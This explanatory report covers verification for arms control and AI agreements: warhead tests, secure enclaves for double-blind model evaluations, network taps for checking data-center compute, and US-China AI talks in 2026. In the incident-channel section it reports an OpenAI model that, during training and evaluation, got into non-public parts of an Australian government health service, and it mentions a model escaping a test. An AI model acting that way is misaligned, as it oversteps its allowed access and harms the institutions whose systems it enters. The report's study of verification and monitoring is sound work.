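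The method protects secrets only if the host follows the rules. If the objects differ, the detectors pick up the difference, which may reveal something about the real design. A cheating host therefore risks its secrets as well as getting caught, and an honest host runs these risks only if it makes a mistake. In the earlier signaling example, a peaceful state refused inspection because it would expose secrets worth 6. If a check like this exposed almost nothing and still caught cheats, peaceful states could accept it, and accepting would be some evidence of their intentions.

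### The 2016 test

In 2016, researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tested the method on 2-inch cubes of aluminum and steel, hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors and a beam from one direction, and repeated each measurement ten times. Each exposure took about four minutes.

When the test object matched the reference, the counts varied no more than chance would explain. The researchers then tested four altered versions. They easily detected a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing one, but an aluminum cube in place of a steel one was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce readings as uneven as those from the aluminum version about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector's verdict would depend on how many false alarms the two sides were willing to accept.

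The test showed that the physics works on simple objects. The same researchers prepared the detectors and judged the results, so the test did not show how well the method would work against a government trying to deceive an inspector. For objects closer to a weapon, the evidence comes from computer simulations. In the 2012 simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

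A larger problem is knowing that the reference warhead is real. If it is a fake, the test proves only that the other objects are the same fake. The inspector could take the reference from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice, since a country is unlikely to arm such missiles with dummies. Both sides would then have to make sure that nobody swapped the warhead before the test. When Princeton University (2016) announced the results, it listed obtaining and confirming this warhead among the unsolved problems, along with looking after the preloaded detectors and safely aiming a neutron beam at a live weapon.

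APS later reported that there had been relatively little progress since the 2014 paper and little need for it. Even a perfected test would cover only the warheads the host presented, not any it had hidden.

### Structured transparency

The warhead test is an example of structured transparency, which means letting a party learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. Andrew Trask, who leads the nonprofit OpenMined, set out the framework with colleagues in 2020. It has five parts:

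| Part | What it requires | How it applies to the warhead test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The checker does not see the underlying data | Nobody records an image of the warhead during the inspection |
| Output privacy | The answer cannot be used to work out the data | A uniform count is the same for any design |
| Input verification | The data are genuine | The reference warhead has to be real |
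| Output verification | The answer comes from the agreed test | The inspector pairs arrays and objects at random |
| Flow governance | No party can change the rules or reuse the information alone | Both sides agree on the measurements and on custody of the detectors |

A check can do well on some parts and fail on another. The warhead test protects privacy well, but there is still no settled way to verify its input. The Open Skies Treaty had careful rules for verifying what the cameras recorded but almost none for where the pictures went afterward.

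### Secure enclaves

AI developers can already buy hardware with secure enclaves, which provide some of these protections. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

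The chip also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. The record contains hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the software is public, each party can build its own copy, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the record before sending any data.

Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They would agree on a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave was running it, and each send in a balance. The program would output which person is richer and delete the numbers.

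Testing an AI model is harder because each side may also want to hide its code. A developer does not want to show how it runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores the answers. *Double Blind Evals* describes a method that lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

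Evaluators want secrecy, just as developers do. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. Some questions are also dangerous to reveal, since a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge about such weapons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this two-sided requirement mutual privacy.

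### From a trial run to real secrets

In 2024, OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute tried this with public material in place of secrets. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation.

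The trial therefore achieved its purpose of showing that staff from two organizations could agree on a joint computation, but it did not show that the system could protect anything valuable. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the trial as a demonstration on private data that developers and regulators could apply at scale today. However, the organizers listed large clusters of chips and the protection of a model's design as unfinished work, and GPT-2's design was fully visible during the trial.

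A trial involving real secrets followed two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other, on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The enclave should slow the model by less than 5 percent, although that figure comes from a 2023 source on the hardware, not this trial.

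Google owned the model and operated the computers, so the evaluators had to rely on the hardware to keep Google out of its own machines. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave cannot rule out all cheating. Its protection could fail if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer colluded, or if the chip's secret numbers leaked. This is a reasonable risk for a safety test between organizations that want to cooperate and have reputations to lose. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

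Rival governments have more reason and more means to attack the hardware. Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on them to protect state secrets from the United States or China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises similar doubts about existing AI chips. A party seeking advantage might even welcome an enclave that it thought only it could break into. Equal access would then reveal more to the side that is stronger in cyber operations, much as a list of targets is more useful to the side with better weapons.

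### Following one claim to an answer

Because of these doubts, some designs for checks between governments try not to rely on any chip that both sides must trust. Suppose a host claims that certain chips ran only an approved model. The host first gives the inspector a fingerprint of the model's weights. The inspector still doesn't have the weights, but the host can't later substitute another model without changing the fingerprint.

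The next step is to record what the data center does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every data link between the data center and the outside world. A tap copies the requests going in and the answers coming out, and turns each record into a hash. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the records. Both sides also monitor the building to make sure no data travels by another route.

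The host needs to know that the tap sends only hashes. An optical splitter gives the host an exact copy of the light signal going to the inspector, so the host can compare the hashes with its own calculations. The inspector needs to know that the host is not hiding messages in ordinary traffic, so the device rewrites incidental details, such as timing and connection numbers, using random numbers that the two sides generate together. This is a practical form of what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, because the host can confirm the limits on what the inspector collects.

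Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host takes the matching records and the model to a secure data center that both sides oversee. Computers there check whether the records and weights match their hashes. They then run the same requests through the approved model, compare the answers with the originals, and give the inspector a yes or a no.

The host can prove that a few of its records are genuine while keeping the rest secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, a standard structure that combines many fingerprints into one. The host can then reveal a single entry and prove that it belongs to the sealed set.

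A fairly small sample can be enough. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

By this formula, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that misreports one record in 1,000, regardless of the total amount of traffic. The same sample has only a 27 percent chance of exposing a host that misreports one record in 10,000, so the two sides have to decide how small a violation matters.

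Re-running a request is useful only if an honest host would get the same answer twice. Computers may add long lists of numbers in different orders, which causes small rounding differences that can change a model's output. Developers can prevent this when they run a finished model. For example, the code for running DeepSeek V4 gives identical results each time.

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually let the host prove mathematically that an answer came from the sealed model, without anyone repeating the computation. In June 2026, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommended relying on repeated computation and physical monitoring until such proofs become practical.

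### What a yes would prove

A yes would show that the sampled answers came from the approved model, but the original claim was also that the chips did nothing else. Taps at the edge of a data center do not directly stop other work inside it. Cankaya and colleagues aim to make it infeasible to get the results of that work out, and they suggest adding taps between the servers to record more of what the chips do.

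The inspector could also compare the declared work with the total time available on the chips. If the approved model accounts for nearly all of that time, too little remains for a large secret training run. This comparison requires a trustworthy count of the chips and a good estimate of how long each job should take. It does not cover chips at undeclared sites, and finding those still depends on satellites, sales records and spies.

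The shared data center may be the hardest part to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since the host would bring its most valuable files to a building its rival helps run. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require both a shared data center and special monitoring hardware.

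### Who has tried to beat these systems?

Cankaya and colleagues published an untested design. They expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months, plus a modest amount of money for parts. Monitoring a real data center would cost more, partly because the host would have to store its traffic for as long as it wanted to be able to prove compliance.

Two hardware projects are testing parts of this approach. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification tools on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the tools, controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

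| Trial | What the researchers tested | Opponent | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2016 | Warhead comparison on metal cubes | None | About 40 minutes of exposure per object |
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | Enclave with a public model and five rows of data | None reported | 28 minutes, mostly for approvals |
| Google and outside evaluators, 2026 | Enclave with a private model and private questions | None reported | Under 5 percent more computing, by an earlier estimate |
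| Amodo, 2026 | Taps and repeated computation on one rack | None reported | Not reported |
| Lucid, 2026 | Verification tools on several racks | Government-funded red team | Not reported |

Lucid's project is the only one of the five with a dedicated opponent, and Amodo's account does not give the project's results. The evidence so far therefore shows that cooperative organizations can run private checks on a small scale. There is much less evidence on whether a check would withstand an attack by a government, the case that matters most for arms control.

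### What still leaks

Even when every part works as intended, the inspector learns more than yes or no. The number and timing of the hashes suggest how busy a data center is. Watching the building reveals something about its size and layout. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving which model answered a request, includes an unusually explicit list of what its zero-knowledge proofs leave visible:

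| What remains visible | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|
| When the developer updates its model | How quickly it is making improvements |
| The length of answers and of the model's hidden reasoning | How much work the model does on each request |
| The timing of responses | How fast the system runs |
| A public log of outages | How reliable the computers are |

Paying customers can already see much of this for a commercial model, so the proof reveals little more. A military model has no outside customers, so all of these details could be new to a rival.

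Small leaks also accumulate. Daley points out that a series of narrow reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state, and he considers some leakage unavoidable.

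A deal can still work with some leakage, however. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections leaked too much for any deal to work, but halving the leakage made one possible. Measuring leakage is therefore useful, because a host that knows roughly how much a check reveals does not have to assume the worst.

### An auditor that deletes what it reads

Some important questions are too open-ended for a fixed test. A computer can confirm that a particular model produced an answer, but deciding whether a developer handled a dangerous test result responsibly requires judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines such questions using medical examples, including an AI assessment of whether an employee is fit for work. Checking the assessment requires a physician's judgment, and the employer should not see the medical records. According to the paper, earlier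 research had already found limits on how quickly anyone can check such work, even without a privacy requirement.

Forethought's AI auditor would use its own judgment to answer agreed questions, then delete the host's data. It would ask for anything important that seemed to be missing from the host's files. It would report its findings to both sides, along with how complete its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

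Unlike a human inspector's memory, a software auditor's data can be deleted, but this would reassure the host only if the host could confirm that no copy remained. Running the auditor in a secure enclave would help, because the chip destroys the key to the enclave's memory when the enclave shuts down. However, enclaves may not withstand attacks by a powerful government. A written report can also reveal much more than a pass-or-fail result, so the host would want limits on its length and contents.

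The auditor would also have to recognize false evidence. A host could use its own AI to prepare the files, and Forethought considers resisting this kind of manipulation much harder than ordinary document analysis. It suggests building a prototype that tries to tell a real set of records from a counterfeit one, and measuring how often it succeeds. For early uses, it proposes legal and financial audits and supplier checks. Forethought has published only a sketch, with no trial of an auditor on an honest or dishonest host.

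## Are confidence-building measures an easier route to restraint than formal verification?

Rival governments are probably years away from trusting tools that could prove compliance without exposing secrets. In the meantime they can agree on confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and observation visits. These are usually easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspections because each side has to concede less. They reduce surprise but don't limit weapons or capabilities, so it is less clear that they produce restraint.

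### Warships and military exercises

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range and cut across each other's paths. The US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, the day before they signed SALT I. Captains had to keep far enough from the ships they were watching to avoid a collision, and could not stage mock attacks on them. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers met every year to go over complaints.

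The agreement did not limit either fleet, provide for inspectors or even set a minimum distance in meters. Serious incidents still became less common, and the officers kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s. Neither navy wanted an accidental collision, so even a party seeking advantage had reason to comply. Violations were also easy to detect, because the other ship's crew could see and film them. The officers discussed violations in private, which probably helped. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the INF Treaty that compliance disputes become much harder to settle once they are public.

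The agreement could not prevent collisions that one side wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow said the American ships had no right to enter.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 applied a similar approach to armies. The United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, agreed to give 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if it involved at least 17,000 troops. A 1975 agreement had called for only 21 days' notice of exercises above 25,000 troops, and had let the host decide whether to invite observers.

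The Stockholm Document also let a state that doubted another's compliance demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987.

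Other governments could also compare the notifications with satellite pictures. If a picture showed 15,000 soldiers in a field and their government had not announced an exercise, others had grounds to ask for an explanation and send inspectors.

### When Russia stopped answering

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990, and its members last updated it in 2011. It lowered the threshold for giving notice of military activities to 9,000 troops and the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000. Members also exchange information on their forces every year. A member worried about another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting.

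Russia found ways around these rules. Exercises held without warning to the troops taking part are exempt from the 42 days' notice, and Russia held one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014 as it was seizing Crimea. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the large Zapad exercise in 2017 and 12,800 for the part of the 2021 exercise held in Belarus, both just below the threshold for observers.

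In April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine, Ukraine used the procedure to request an explanation, and Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. Ukraine tried again in February 2022. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, skipped that meeting too, and invaded nine days later.

The procedure therefore gave a warning but did not restrain Russia. A government planning only an exercise could easily have calmed its neighbors by explaining itself, so Russia's silence was some evidence of worse intentions. However, Western governments already had satellite pictures and other intelligence suggesting the same thing, and the document set no penalty for refusing to answer.

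Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have a weaker record. In 1986, members agreed to report each year on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For more than three decades, fewer than half did so in a typical year, and nobody inspects the reports that arrive. The Soviet Union began filing in 1987 while it was running the world's largest biological weapons program. Russia admitted to an offensive program in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The low return rate is also weak evidence of members' intentions, because many of the missing reports are from small countries with few relevant laboratories and few staff to fill in forms.

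### What New START allowed each side to count

New START, which took effect in 2011, shows what formal verification can add. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged full lists of these forces twice a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identifying number, and notified each other when one moved or changed status.

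Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

One missile per visit is a small sample. The formula given earlier for checking AI records gives ten random checks a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation if one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and an 89 percent chance if one in five did. The inspections were therefore better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a few extra warheads, and both governments accepted that standard.

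The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic halted them. The full quota for nine years was 324, so they used practically every inspection they were allowed. By early 2023 they had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from traveling. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said it was absurd for the West to ask to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them, referring to drone strikes on bomber airfields. He was objecting to admitting a government that he considered a party to the war, rather than to revealing the locations of the airfields, which are visible from space.

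Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits anyway. The United States stopped sending its own data and notifications over the following months. US officials could no longer certify the number of Russian warheads, though they thought any excess over the limit was small. Both countries continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so in this case a confidence-building measure outlasted the formal verification system.

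In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. According to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

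### Three inspections or seven

Insisting on proof can also prevent a deal. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. It asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960 and had lowered its request to seven by February 1963, but Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three.

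A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated that two to four inspections would be enough, while Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and then looked foolish when the Americans wanted more.

The value of four extra inspections depended on how many tremors remained unexplained and how many tests a cheat needed. Suppose inspectors choose at random among the suspicious events of a single year, and that an inspection always recognizes a test:

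| Suspicious events in a year | Secret tests among them | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 50 | 3 | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 3 | 71% | 99% |

The state in the earlier example complies only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. With 50 suspicious events, neither three nor seven inspections would deter it. With ten events, seven inspections would deter even a single test, while three would deter only a series. Supporters of a ban could argue that one secret test had little military use, and opponents could reply that the Soviet Union might need only one. Better seismology could do more to deter cheating than extra inspections, because it reduced the number of unexplained events.

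The two governments gave up on banning underground tests and in August 1963 signed a treaty banning all others. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the full ban. President Kennedy would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, where some members thought even seven inspections were too few. Still, without a full ban, the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than 1,000 underground tests between them. It is hard to see how a few hidden Soviet tests, which the extra inspections were supposed to prevent, could have fueled the arms race as much.

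### Who decides what is adequate?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of these disputes Daley draws on, argues that science can narrow the disagreement about verification but not settle it. Instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk their country should accept.

Parties can also exploit uncertainty about what verification can detect. In 1959, American scientists calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A small American test in 1966 confirmed the effect, showing a reduction by a factor of about 70. But a cheat would need suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed and some confidence that no radioactive gas would escape. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well the method might work, while supporters stressed its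 difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much verification was enough.

Joint experiments settled some narrower questions. In 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Geology was part of the problem. The rock under the main Soviet test site absorbs less of an explosion's energy than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, with new verification rules.

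A broader effort began in 1976, when an international Group of Scientific Experts started working out how countries could share seismic data. The group ran three large trials between 1984 and the mid-1990s, and negotiators used its ideas in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Its work could begin before governments agreed on a ban, and it served as a confidence-building measure while also preparing for formal verification.

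The political argument continued despite two decades of shared evidence. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents said monitors could miss very small tests. The treaty has never entered into force, and the problem of small tests remains. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

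### How demands for proof can feed on themselves

Daley expects the same kind of dispute over AI, and thinks better technology could make it worse. His example is the bargain mentioned earlier, in which the United States and China announce their largest training runs in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A secretariat that both countries govern would compare the records with chip inventories, and could ask to visit a site if it found a discrepancy.

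The host fears that the secretariat's data will reveal more than compliance, so it restricts what it hands over. This leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the deal at home then point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

The earlier example of inspections that leak military information can show how this might happen:

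| Development | Highest safe detection | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% |
| AI analysis of satellite data raises outside detection from 30% to 40% | 60% | 60% |
| The same AI learns half as much again from each visit | 53% | 60% |
| Opponents publicize a new way to hide a training run, and legislators want more certainty | 53% | 70% |

The first improvement makes a deal just possible. By the end, the inspector has better tools, but the two sides are further from agreement than when they started. This result depends on the numbers, and a deal would become easier if the AI improved outside detection much more than it improved what inspectors learned from a visit.

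Opponents of an AI agreement could raise many objections to it. Daley asks how large a secret training run the system would have to detect, how quickly, and how it should count a run that a developer splits among several companies or countries. More efficient training methods could also let a developer stay below the size limit and still build a model the limit was meant to prevent. Some of these objections would reveal serious defects, but others would be what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

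Daley suggests slowing the cycle by testing the equipment before governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists from both countries, perhaps working unofficially at first, would measure what each tool can detect and what information it leaks, and publish the ranges of uncertainty where it was safe to do so. Any demand for more access would then have to rest on tested evidence. AI is changing too fast for this work to take as long as it took the seismologists, so he proposes short rounds of testing and revision. The approach would not help against opponents who reject any agreement, but it might persuade undecided legislators.

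### The AI channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China have begun with confidence-building measures. Officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade consultations in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. That phrase appears in both governments' statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one used "AI".

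ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of these steps limits what either country can build, and the public record leaves a lot open:

| Step | What the governments have announced | What they have not explained |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | A shared list of topics, or what the talks should produce |
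| Incident channel | A way to warn each other of AI incidents | Which incidents count, who answers, and what happens next |
| Military crisis communications | A memorandum to be signed | Most of its contents |
| Human involvement in military decisions | By the American account, no major operation without a human | What counts as involvement, and how either side would show it |

On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. This was still unclear seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's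 technical accident for an attack.

The same article describes an incident from June 2026 that shows the difficulty. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report. If Beijing found it first, it would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

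A channel for reporting AI incidents also lacks some of what made the Incidents at Sea Agreement work. Both crews witness a near miss between ships, but a model's escape from a test may show up only in the developer's own records. A government cannot report an incident that its companies have not told it about. Reporting one also reveals something about what the model can do and how well its developer controls it. Both governments have reason to prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but each may prefer to keep quiet about one that the other has not noticed.

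A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China has cut off or declined military contact in the kind of crisis the new channel is meant for. It cut off several military contacts in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What happened in November

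The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. On November 11, the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that work on a new round of the dialogue had begun. Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes found neither topic in China's public summary, and as of November 17 the governments had not announced a date.

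On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The leaders were friendly in Shenzhen, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip disputes as unresolved. After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing.

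Bessent described the most specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the pledge from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Either version would go further than the 2024 affirmation by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

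*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a missile that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software launched, and an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is involved only in a formal sense. A government can also want to avoid accidents and still seek advantage. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement, but in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

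Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement gave no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association reports, no steps toward limiting arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One possible sign of movement was that Xi's own statement left out China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But an omission is weak evidence, and earlier talks have been fragile. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

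### Do small steps lead to binding limits?

Supporters of confidence-building measures often see them as a first step toward binding limits. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, similarly argued that US-China cooperation should start with farm trade, since an easy success can build trust for harder subjects. The best historical example is the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which Moscow accepted inspections of military exercises a year before it accepted much more intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty. But Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and SALT I were signed a day apart, so neither could have led to the other, and the two countries never went on to limit their navies' ordinary warships.

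Stockholm probably did contribute something. Soviet officers gained experience of admitting foreign inspectors when relatively little was at stake, and both sides learned how an inspection worked in practice. The Group of Scientific Experts gave later negotiators a tested system. Both efforts produced procedures or data that a treaty could use. A dialogue limited to exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits would contribute much less.

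Critics worry that small steps will replace binding limits, because governments can point to them when the public demands action. The 1963 partial test ban was itself a binding limit, but it shows how this can happen. Radioactive fallout had been a major reason for public opposition to nuclear testing, and once tests moved underground, much of the pressure for a full ban disappeared. But the partial ban was a loss only if a full ban was within reach, and the argument over inspections suggests it may not have been. Similarly, the new AI channel does not displace a US-China limit on training runs, because no such limit is close to agreement. It could later, if leaders treated it as sufficient.

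A third view is that confidence-building measures reward governments that only want to look cooperative. This is the most convincing criticism of the Shenzhen declaration. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status", and he gave up nothing in return. In the signaling examples, a promise that hostile states can make just as easily as peaceful ones does not help a rival tell them apart. Soviet declarations about biological research were of this kind because nobody could check them.

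The criticism is weaker for measures that make a lie or a refusal visible. Under the Stockholm Document, a state that hid a large exercise risked an inspection within 36 hours. The Vienna Document's deadlines showed that Russia was refusing to explain its troop deployments, though they could not force it to withdraw. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not depend on good intentions, because both navies benefited from avoiding accidental collisions.

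The AI incident channel could move in this direction without inspections. The two governments could agree on a list of incidents that each must report, such as a model breaking into the other country's computers, and a deadline for answering questions. A country that found an intrusion in its own networks could then check whether it had received a warning. The agreement would reveal nothing about incidents that stayed inside a laboratory, and it would not slow either country's AI development. But repeated silence would become evidence that a country was breaking the agreement, which it cannot be while the two sides have not defined their obligations.

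## Does knowing a rival's capabilities slow a race or speed it?

Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 100 units of compute on a single training run. Knowing whether a rival stayed under 100 establishes compliance, but knowing how much it used also reveals capability, because the amount helps show how far ahead or behind it is. The argument that checking helps those who want restraint rests on compliance, but many tools reveal capability too. Daley expects that an inspector confirming that a run stayed under a limit might ask how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilize its compute for something larger.

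### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowing rivals' capabilities affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

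A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the winner's safety level with two teams, once neither can gain by changing its own choice. Safety cannot exceed 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster if *e* = 1 and µ = 2 |
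|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ / 2*e* | 0% |
| Only their own capability | *c* / (1 + *e*) | 33% |
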